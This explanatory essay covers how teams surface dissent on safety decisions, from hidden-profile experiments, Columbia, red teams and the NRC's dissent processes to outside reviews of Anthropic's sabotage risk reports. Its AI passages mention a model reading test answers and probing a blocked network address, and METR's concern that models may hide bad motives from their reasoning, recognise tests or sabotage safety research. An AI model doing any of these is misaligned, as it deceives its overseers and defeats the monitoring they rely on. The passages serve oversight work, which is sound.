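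For example, three reviewers must decide whether to halt the suspicious training run. They have agreed to halt it if the chance of a hazard is above 10%, which is the right threshold if a missed hazard would be nine times as bad as a false stop. All three know that the automatic monitor raised no alarm and that an earlier run with the same settings was harmless. On that evidence alone, each would put the chance of a hazard at 2%. But each has also noticed one sign that is four times as likely to appear in a hazardous run as in a safe one.

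| Reviewer's job | What only this reviewer knows | Reviewer's estimate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the logs | The model opened a file containing test answers | 7.5% | Continue |
| Runs the evaluations | The improvement disappears on new tests | 7.5% | Continue |
| Looks after the servers | The model tried to reach a blocked network address | 7.5% | Continue |

A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Each sign multiplies the odds by four, so a reviewer who knows of one sign puts them at 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. Someone who knew of all three would put them at 64 to 49, or about 57%. The reviewers vote unanimously to continue a run that is more likely hazardous than safe. Even two signs would have been enough to halt it, since they raise the chance to about 25%.

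The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If one logging fault produced all three, together they would be little stronger evidence than one alone. The reviewers can't check this until they have mentioned the signs, but each reviewer can reasonably stay quiet because each sign alone seems too weak to take up the meeting's time.

### Whether disagreement helps a group find the answer

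In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups divided between two wrong options chose the right option slightly less often (12%) than groups that leaned towards the same wrong option (24%). Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement at the start to help, as it should if groups fail because they agree too soon. But their method only loosely controlled what people preferred. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed a tighter test.

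Researchers asked students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of each profile, and from those parts the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The students studied their information, wrote down a preference and handed back their notes. The researchers then put them into groups of three based on their preferences, and told each group that its members did not all have the same information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The results cover 135 groups.

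| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The third row is the most interesting for a safety team because even a dissenter who was wrong seems to have helped the group, by making members explain themselves. Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences, found that they matched and chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. The extra discussion helped because it brought out facts about the best candidate, whom nobody had favoured. A researcher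 with a mistaken theory of why the training scores jumped could likewise lead colleagues to the real cause.

Disagreement helped only to a limited extent, though. About three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong still failed, and the difference between them and the unanimous groups was only just statistically significant. Having a member who was right helped more, but over a third of those groups still chose badly. Groups whose members preferred three different candidates did no better than groups with a single dissenter.

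An earlier experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues (2002) had less encouraging results for lone dissenters. Only 5% of groups with one dissenter found the right answer, compared with half of the groups with three different preferences. Someone in each of the more divided groups had the right answer from the start, which may explain their success.

The participants were students solving a puzzle with a correct answer, and they had no careers to protect. They also believed the views they defended, so the results don't show what a devil's advocate would achieve. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the surveys that disagreement can improve a decision, because the researchers arranged the disagreement and could check the answer.

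### How the doubts about Columbia got lost

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit.

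Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, the head of systems integration at Johnson Space Center, about getting them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his request to a manager in his own engineering organisation. Hale and Austin both enquired with the Defense Department, which could take such pictures.

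Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group responsible for decisions during the flight. When she heard about the enquiries, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. The managers she asked knew of none, and she ended the effort without asking Rocha's team. His request had gone up the engineering hierarchy rather than to the people running the mission. The engineers now had to show that they needed the pictures, but the best evidence would have been damage that only the pictures could reveal. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it. He later told the board that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

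On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to another manager, Don McCormack, who then summarised it aloud for Ham's team. They had relied on a computer model that its developers had tested only on much smaller pieces of debris, and they were unsure exactly where the foam had struck. McCormack's summary left out most of this uncertainty but kept the conclusion that the damage did not threaten the flight. Three days earlier, Ham had said that the foam was not really a factor because there was little anyone could do about it. Rocha attended the meeting on the 24th but said nothing, and later told ABC News that he had felt too low in the organisation to speak.

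Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Pictures might have allowed a rescue. NASA engineers who studied the question for the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible if managers had discovered the damage early enough.

Fear and deference explain the unsent email and Rocha's silence, but not the lost requests, because the engineers had already spoken up several times. Their requests went to different managers, and nobody put them together and saw that several groups were worried. NASA later created a formal procedure for dissent, but even a shared list of open requests, with a name beside each, might have helped Ham find out whom to ask.

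### Running the meeting

A manager can change how a meeting runs much faster than they can change how safe people feel speaking up. One simple change is to have everyone write down a judgement before anyone speaks. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but did so much less often when they could write their answers privately.

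The form should ask for the evidence behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself, especially anything the writer has seen that colleagues may not have. Every group in Schulz-Hardt's experiment wrote down verdicts before talking, and 26 of the 28 unanimous groups still chose the wrong pilot. The chair may do well to circulate the evidence before the verdicts. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the evidence and made worse decisions. If all the verdicts are the same, the chair should allow more time for discussion, since unanimous groups are the most likely to stop early.

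The leader should state a preference last, because people who know what the leader wants have less reason to volunteer evidence against it. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, some leaders held back their own opinion and encouraged discussion, while others stated a preference early. Groups with the first kind of leader brought up more facts and proposed more solutions. The experiment didn't separate the effect of holding back from that of encouraging discussion, and more solutions aren't necessarily better ones. A leader who has important evidence should still share it early. Ham's remark that nothing could be done about the foam, for example, included a claim that engineers could have checked, but because Ham was the chair, people also learned from it which answer to expect.

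Having junior members speak first has a long history. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, has the less senior judges give their opinions first in capital cases. The modern evidence is indirect. Low rank was the most common reason for silence in Milliken's interviews, and laboratory experiments on "information cascades" show that early speakers can have too much influence even among people of equal rank. In a 1997 study by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, participants each saw a private clue and guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. After a few matching guesses, participants often agreed with the others even when their own clue pointed to the other urn.

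That result also shows the limits of letting juniors speak first, since the second junior has already heard the first. New researchers can also find it unpleasant to give a verdict before anyone else. It is gentler to start by asking what they have seen in their own part of the work that worries them. Written judgements protect independence better than speaking order does, so the order matters most when a decision is too urgent to collect them.

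Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no preserves doubts that a vote would hide. In the training run example, all three people would vote to continue, and the chair wouldn't learn that any of them was worried. If each instead reports an estimate of 7.5%, having started at 2%, the chair can tell that each has seen something worrying and ask what it was. Just averaging the estimates would give 7.5% again and miss the hazard.

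Numbers convey uncertainty more precisely than words. In the 1950s the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. If the Columbia engineers had given Ham's team a probability, their uncertain analysis would at least have been harder to turn into a plain statement that the flight was safe.

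Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. If a team's threshold is a 1% chance of a serious accident, its members need to be able to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and serious accidents are too rare for them to learn whether they can. It is safer to ask each member for a range and for the observation that would move their estimate across the threshold. Two reviewers who give 0.5% and 2% may then discover that one of them has never seen the network logs.

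## Using devil's advocates and red teams

In the experiment with the pilot candidates, groups did better when a member sincerely disagreed, even if that member was wrong. A team whose members all agree has no sincere dissenter, but it can appoint someone to object. A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the option a group prefers. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, a system or an assessment to find its faults. Managers like both because colleagues have less reason to resent people whose job is to object. Experiments on whether assigned dissent works seem at first to contradict each other.

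### What the experiments compared

The best-known experiment in favour is a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, in which groups of business students analysed a company's situation and recommended a strategy. In groups using devil's advocacy, half the members wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions. The other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept it. In groups using dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to propose a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. The remaining groups simply talked until they reached a consensus.

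Both adversarial methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) examined the source of adversarial methods' advantage in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. Groups that used an adversarial method outperformed the average of their own members working alone, while consensus groups did not. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments published by then and found that devil's advocacy gave better results than an expert's recommendation presented without criticism. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. A later summary by Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reports an improvement from both methods.

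None of these comparisons included a sincere dissenter, but a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth with Connell, Rogers and Brown did. They compared what people thought about after hearing someone who held a minority view and after hearing a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already had.

The listeners in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate believed, which might have explained the result. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore tested three kinds of devil's advocate. Listeners knew that the first agreed with the assigned argument and that the second disagreed with it, but didn't know what the third believed. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of people's solutions, and authentic dissent did better than all three.

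Managers can learn the most from the first kind, because that devil's advocate believed the argument and still had less effect than someone who made it without being assigned the role. The assignment seems to weaken what the person says, so asking the team's one real sceptic to "play devil's advocate" may reduce the sceptic's influence. Interviewed by Ilaria Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes the difference to belief rather than information. People rethink an issue when they discover that a colleague really sees it differently, and they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

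In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey gave groups of managers and other employees a business decision and let them choose what further information to read. Groups tend to pick material that supports the option they already favour. In this study too, sincere disagreement reduced that tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a losing course of action (*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*). Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both sincere disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role seems to have helped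 members use a disagreement they already had rather than create one.

The findings are compatible because the researchers compared devil's advocates with different things. Assigned criticism is usually better than none, and authentic dissent is usually better still. The form of the assignment probably matters too. Schweiger's critics worked through a written plan, and the planners could not finish until they had dealt with the criticism. This is much closer to a red team than to one person arguing against the group in a meeting.

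Nemeth makes an exception for a similar practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm has someone spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then defend that case under questioning. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get by design, but gives no figures on whether it improves returns.

### Three organisations that made opposition a job

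For about four centuries, the Catholic Church employed an official to argue against making people saints. Pope Sixtus V established the office of promoter of the faith in 1587, and its holder became known as the devil's advocate. Supporters of a candidate submitted evidence of virtue and miracles. The promoter wrote objections, and the supporters' lawyer had to answer them before the case could go forward.

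In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced this contest with something closer to historical research. The local bishop gathers the evidence, an official in Rome supervises a study of the candidate's life, and the promoter chairs the theologians who assess it. John Paul II declared 482 saints, compared with about 98 under all the earlier popes of the twentieth century. The increase is weak evidence that the devil's advocate had been holding the numbers down, because the Church also reduced the number of miracles it required, and John Paul II wanted more saints from more countries. It is also impossible to tell from the count whether the decisions got worse, since nobody has an independent test of sainthood. The Church can still hear from opponents who were not assigned to object. In Mother Teresa's case it took evidence from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a book attacking her.

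Israel's military intelligence directorate created a devil's-advocate unit after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Its analysts had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and they explained away contrary signs. The unit's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, said in 2007 that the unit used experienced officers whom the analysts respected. These officers criticised the directorate's assessments, wrote papers arguing the opposite and examined drastic changes that nobody expected. Their papers went straight to the director and other senior decision makers.

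The unit did not prevent another surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. Israeli media later reported that the unit's head had circulated papers in the preceding weeks disputing the common view that Hamas was deterred. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the papers pointed to an invasion or only to rising tension.

A more specific warning came from outside the unit. According to The New York Times, a veteran analyst in Israel's signals intelligence agency wrote in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a mass-assault plan that Israel had obtained. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. So Israel had both assigned and authentic dissent, and its defences were still unprepared. The unit may have prevented other mistakes in the fifty years between the two attacks, but it is hard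 to know how many.

CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell right after the 11 September 2001 attacks and asked it to make senior officials uncomfortable. Its staff write short memos that question common assumptions. One from 2010, published by WikiLeaks, considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The memo carried a notice that the Red Cell's job was to provoke thought and offer an alternative view. That role makes it easy to circulate unwelcome ideas, but it also lets officials ignore them. There is little public evidence that the memos have changed decisions.

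The effect of a red team is easier to see when it attacks a specific estimate. In *The Finish*, the journalist Mark Bowden describes how American officials assessed whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Some CIA analysts who had worked on the case were as much as 95% sure he was. In 2011, a separate group of analysts went over the same evidence and gave estimates of about 40% to 60%. President Obama still ordered the raid, but he treated the odds that bin Laden was there as roughly even.

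### A red team for a lab's own safety case

AI labs mostly use red teams to attack their models. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which attacks the company's arguments that its models are safe. The team's leader explains its work in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The people who test the models and build the safeguards are the first line of defence, and the stress-testing team is the second, looking for holes in their reports. The team's feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions about releasing models and training more powerful ones.

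The team also deliberately builds models that misbehave, so that it can test safety arguments on cases it knows are dangerous. If nobody can find a convincing argument that an advanced model is safe, these models also provide concrete evidence for a pause.

In 2025 the team reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice run for a kind of safety report that Anthropic expected to need later. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. They judged this risk to be very low but not negligible.

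Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. According to Anthropic (2025), the stress-testing team could read the passages the company cut from the public version. An Anthropic researcher says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many results and wrote what was essentially a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

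Bowman and colleagues revised the report but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. Anthropic published the reviews alongside the report, so readers could judge the unresolved points for themselves.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the conclusion but disputes parts of the argument. Anthropic had relied heavily on tests of how Claude behaves, and on the expectation that a model planning something complicated would reveal it in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might learn to hide a bad motive without writing anything about it, and might recognise when it was being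 tested. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data.

METR's most productive question was about training. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without behaving any better, which makes its reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Claude's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, and Bowman and colleagues say the work with reviewers also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. Arguing about the original text would not have exposed this mistake, because the text was based on something people inside the company wrongly believed.

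An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The drop shows that the authors responded to criticism, but not whether they fixed the most important problems.

METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and by publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly notes that Anthropic's later risk reports, though valuable for their transparency, still rely largely on self-reporting.

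In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections to the evidence are that Claude might have recognised some of the tests as artificial and that Anthropic had done too little to establish the limits of what Claude could do.

On the second point, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, and reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, though it could not tell how much. The five may also have misunderstood the question at first.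 A follow-up like this is more trustworthy if it also includes the people who gave the reassuring answer.

Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR kept its complaint about the survey and its concern that Claude could recognise tests.

In May METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

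METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating in all three reviews, so the reviews don't show what the company would do if a reviewer rejected one. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", but it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

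The August report appeared without such an outside review. In April Anthropic (2026) had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both point out that the Trust had not done so. The report did include a review by Claude. An AI system can work through a 186-page document quickly, and according to Mowshowitz this one raised some real concerns. But Claude can't independently review whether it has hidden faults itself.

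Anthropic examined eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz, working only from the published report, made the more basic objection that Anthropic had prepared for these dangers, so its success against them is weak evidence about a danger nobody had listed.

### Setting up a review that can change a decision

An internal team knows where the weak points are, but depends on the company for pay and promotion. Outside reviewers have less to lose, though they need the company's permission to see confidential evidence and often to publish. METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, yet Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It didn't, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential details. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a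 review. A lab can also make reviews somewhat more independent by having someone other than the project's leader choose the reviewers. Anthropic's Trust now has the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

Access to people matters as much as access to documents, as METR's question about training showed. Timing matters as well. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after the model's release, and was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on whether to release a model or start a dangerous experiment would not have that evidence. A review meant to affect the decision has to begin early enough for a bad result to delay the work.

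Someone also has to answer the findings. The Church's old procedure required this, since a case could not proceed until the candidate's lawyer had dealt with the objections. A lab could give each finding to a named manager, who must fix the problem, arrange a test or explain in writing why neither is necessary. The person making the final decision should see which findings remain open. METR's grading helps by separating minor issues from those that cast doubt on a claim and those that could overturn the conclusion. Objections that staff raise on their own initiative need a formal route as well.

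There is little evidence on how often to rotate red team members. Long-serving members know the systems and the people, but colleagues learn to predict their objections, and friendships may soften their criticism. Newcomers lack the knowledge to find subtle faults. Replacing one or two members at a time seems a sensible compromise. Members who will return to the project they are criticising may hold back, so their next job shouldn't depend on the project's leader.

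Even a well-designed exercise can become a ritual. During the Vietnam War, the American official George Ball opposed escalation from within the government. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in The Atlantic in 1968 that colleagues turned Ball into their official devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel he had fought for his view, the others could feel they had heard the opposing case, and the escalation continued. Ball sincerely held his view, but his colleagues treated it as a role, which Nemeth's experiments suggest would make it less effective.

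One warning sign is that reviews never change a plan, although this could also mean that the plans are good. A better check is how many known faults the reviewers find. Suppose that 20% of a lab's safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers mistakenly report one in 10% of the sound arguments. The value of a clean review then depends on how many of the flawed arguments they catch:

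| Flawed arguments that reviewers catch | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.7% |

In the first row, the review provides no information because reviewers are as likely to object to a sound argument as to a flawed one. If they raise no objections, the chance of a flaw is still 20%, but managers who don't know the catch rate may feel reassured.

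A lab can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in some old safety reports and mixing those reports with unaltered ones. METR recommends a similar test for the software that monitors Claude, using models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Reviewers will probably do worse on real errors, because planted errors are limited to those somebody has already thought of.

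## Giving dissent a formal channel

A dissent channel is a formal route by which an organisation must receive, examine and answer a member's objection. Unlike a red team, which is assigned to look for faults, the channel serves people who have found a fault, or think they have, without being asked. Arthur Schlesinger's memorandum on the Bay of Pigs reached the president, but nobody had a duty to reply to it.

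In the United States, NASA, the State Department, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, have each run formal dissent channels for at least two decades. Frontier AI labs built their newer channels mainly for reporting misconduct.

### Before and after a decision at the nuclear regulator

The NRC has one process for objecting to a draft and another for objecting to a settled position. The agency has recently begun to change both, so this section describes the steps in its 2020 and 2023 directives.

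Before the NRC issues an important document, such as a licence approval, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they agree. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. Under NRC (2020), the employee normally has to try an informal discussion first. If that fails, they fill in a form with their reasons and proposed alternatives, and their supervisor adds comments. A senior manager above the person who will sign the document oversees the review and appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the issues with the objector and writes an answer if the objector wants one. The form then goes to everyone who has to sign, and colleagues who have already agreed may change their minds.

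The NRC normally can't issue the document until the senior manager has approved the answer. In the rare case that it has to go out sooner, the person signing it must first consult the Office of Enforcement, which runs both processes. There is no fixed time limit. Managers should extend the document's schedule if the objection needs more time, and they may not hold the objector responsible for the delay.

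An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The form asks for the safety significance of the issue and what will happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. NRC (2023) sets a goal for each step:

| Step | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|
| The programme manager screens the objection | 10 |
| The filer and the decision-maker try to settle it informally | 10 |
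| The agency appoints a panel | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| The head of the responsible office decides and gives written reasons | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the filer may supply. Its chair usually comes from a different office and can't be the filer's boss or their boss's boss. Members may not consider the filer's motives or qualifications. But the panel only advises, and the head of the office can reject its findings.

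An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the most senior member of the agency's staff, who aims to answer within 77 business days. A case that includes an appeal can therefore take 227 business days, or more than ten months, without missing a deadline. Filing doesn't automatically suspend the disputed position, although senior officials should act on an objection that appears to involve an immediate danger. The filer must keep doing their assigned work, even if it depends on a decision they think is wrong.

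### NASA and the State Department

After it lost the shuttle Columbia, NASA set up a second line of authority beside its project managers, who control the budget and schedule. Engineers, safety officers and medical officers who hold "technical authority" have their own reporting chain and separate funding, so their funding doesn't depend on a manager who is behind schedule.

Under NASA's project-management rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. To dissent formally, the two sides write a joint paper with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They present it to the next level of both project management and technical authority, and the dispute can go as far as the head of the agency. The joint paper is the part most worth copying, because two people who have to list the facts they agree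 on will soon discover whether they disagree about the chance of an accident or about how large a chance is acceptable.

NASA tries to resolve a dissent before acting. A project manager may proceed "at risk" while the dissent is unresolved, but has to tell the next level up.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway, and the two men accepted this, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, which doesn't show that Scolese and O'Connor were wrong, since a seriously risky flight will still usually succeed. But unlike the managers of Columbia's flight, Griffin knew who objected and why when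 he made his decision.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Its rules have long let American employees send a message about a substantive foreign-policy issue they can't raise fully through normal routes. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, passes the message to senior officials and writes the reply. The rules forbid reprisals, but the author can't appeal.

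| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA formal dissent | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who write or review the document | Employees and contractors | Members of a project or programme | American employees |
| Who answers | Senior manager above the document's signer | Head of the responsible office, after a panel reports | Next level of management and technical authority | Policy Planning Staff |
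| Deadline | The document's own schedule | 135 business days | None fixed | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, reply normally in 30 to 60 |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion later | To the executive director, for employees only | To each higher level, up to the administrator | None |
| Does the action wait? | Normally | Not automatically | If possible, but the manager may proceed at risk | No |
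| What becomes public | The form, if the filer asks and managers agree | A summary and the case file, if the filer asks and managers agree | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely |

Twenty-three diplomats at the American embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel in July 2021 to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, replied to the message, and Kabul fell in mid-August. When a congressional committee later demanded the message, Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their dissent. In 2023 he let committee members see a redacted copy. Confidentiality may well encourage frankness, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the State Department took the warning seriously.

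### A dispute over earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, for several years. In 2008, researchers identified a new fault close to the plant. Peck came to believe that this fault and others nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He thought the NRC shouldn't let the plant run until its owner had shown that essential equipment would survive. He first filed a non-concurrence on a related inspection report.

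In July 2013 Peck filed a Differing Professional Opinion, and the NRC appointed a panel. The head of the office responsible for reactors rejected his objection in May 2014. Peck appealed in June, and the executive director for operations, Mark Satorius, upheld the decision in September. According to the agency, there was no urgent safety problem because the owner had already assessed the plant against a larger earthquake on a different fault.

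The process took about fourteen months, and the plant ran throughout. If Peck had been right, people living nearby would have faced the danger that whole time. But an employee with an unwelcome view got an independent review and two written answers from senior officials, which few companies offer.

Panels don't always side with management, and they have found the NRC both too strict and too lenient. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, describes a case in which the NRC cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations in 2017. An NRC staff member objected that they weren't violations, and the panel agreed that the agency lacked justification. Another panel upheld a staff complaint that the agency had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at a plant in Washington state.

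A panel can also reject an objection and still find something to fix. One NRC official, Pruett, disputed the agency's decision to let a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days with an emergency diesel generator out of service. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel included one of Pruett's preferred candidates and three people chosen by management, most of whom sided with management. Yet the panel made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals. One concerned the plant owner's successive requests, first for 21 days and then for 62, which the NRC's guidance didn't cover.

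### How often people file

The NRC's staff filed 28 Differing Professional Opinions between 2004 and 2014 (NRC, 2014). The agency issued 24 decisions in that time but didn't report how many changed anything. It had roughly 3,800 employees, so it received about one objection per 1,350 employee-years. At that rate, a lab with 300 researchers would receive one every four or five years. So if a small team has received no formal objections, it can infer almost nothing about whether its members have doubts.

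The American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* reports that the NRC's processes are currently used about ten times a year or fewer. An NRC official quoted there calls the agency "pretty slow" at resolving these disputes and says many of them aren't very significant for safety. A law and an executive order have pushed the agency to become more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also recommends improving both processes as part of reforming the agency.

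Comparable figures for the other two agencies are hard to find. The State Department's channel usually gets only a handful of messages a year, though some have many signatures. About 1,000 people signed a 2017 message against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. When the NRC compared its processes with other organisations', it found that NASA measured the performance of its own processes only through questions in safety-culture surveys. Harrison (2018) reports the comparison in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* and explains that a simple count would be a poor measure, because filings can fall when managers settle disagreements sooner or when people become afraid to file, and can also rise for good or bad reasons.

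### What happens to people who file

The NRC's two sets of evidence about retaliation seem to conflict. In 2014 the agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine thought management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. But the survey left out everyone who had quit or retired, and anyone who suffered badly for filing had good reason to leave.

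The same year, a survey prompted complaints in Congress. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that Senator Ed Markey's staff had heard from a growing number of NRC whistleblowers who believed the agency was systematically retaliating against them. An NRC spokesman pointed out in reply that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had once filed a formal objection himself.

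A later NRC study, released through NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), covered people who had used either process. Many believed they had suffered for it, for example through lower performance ratings or exclusion from work. The study reports these as perceptions, not as evidence that retaliation was widespread. It also cites a 2010 audit by the agency's inspector general, who found that several people's ratings fell immediately after they filed a non-concurrence but couldn't establish that the filing was the cause.

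According to Utility Dive, an unredacted copy of the NRC's study showed that every filer of a Differing Professional Opinion who answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. That may be only a few people. The NRC removed the percentages before releasing the study because so few had filed that readers might have identified them. A lab would have the same problem with its own figures. It could combine several years of answers or have an outside body collect them, and it should include people who have left.

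Many people who have never filed expect trouble. In a 2015 survey of NRC staff, about a third thought that using the processes would harm a person's career, and about half didn't know. Around 15% were unwilling to use them, and 82% of those (about 12% of the staff) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The general climate had improved, though. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with most of the increase coming by 2009.

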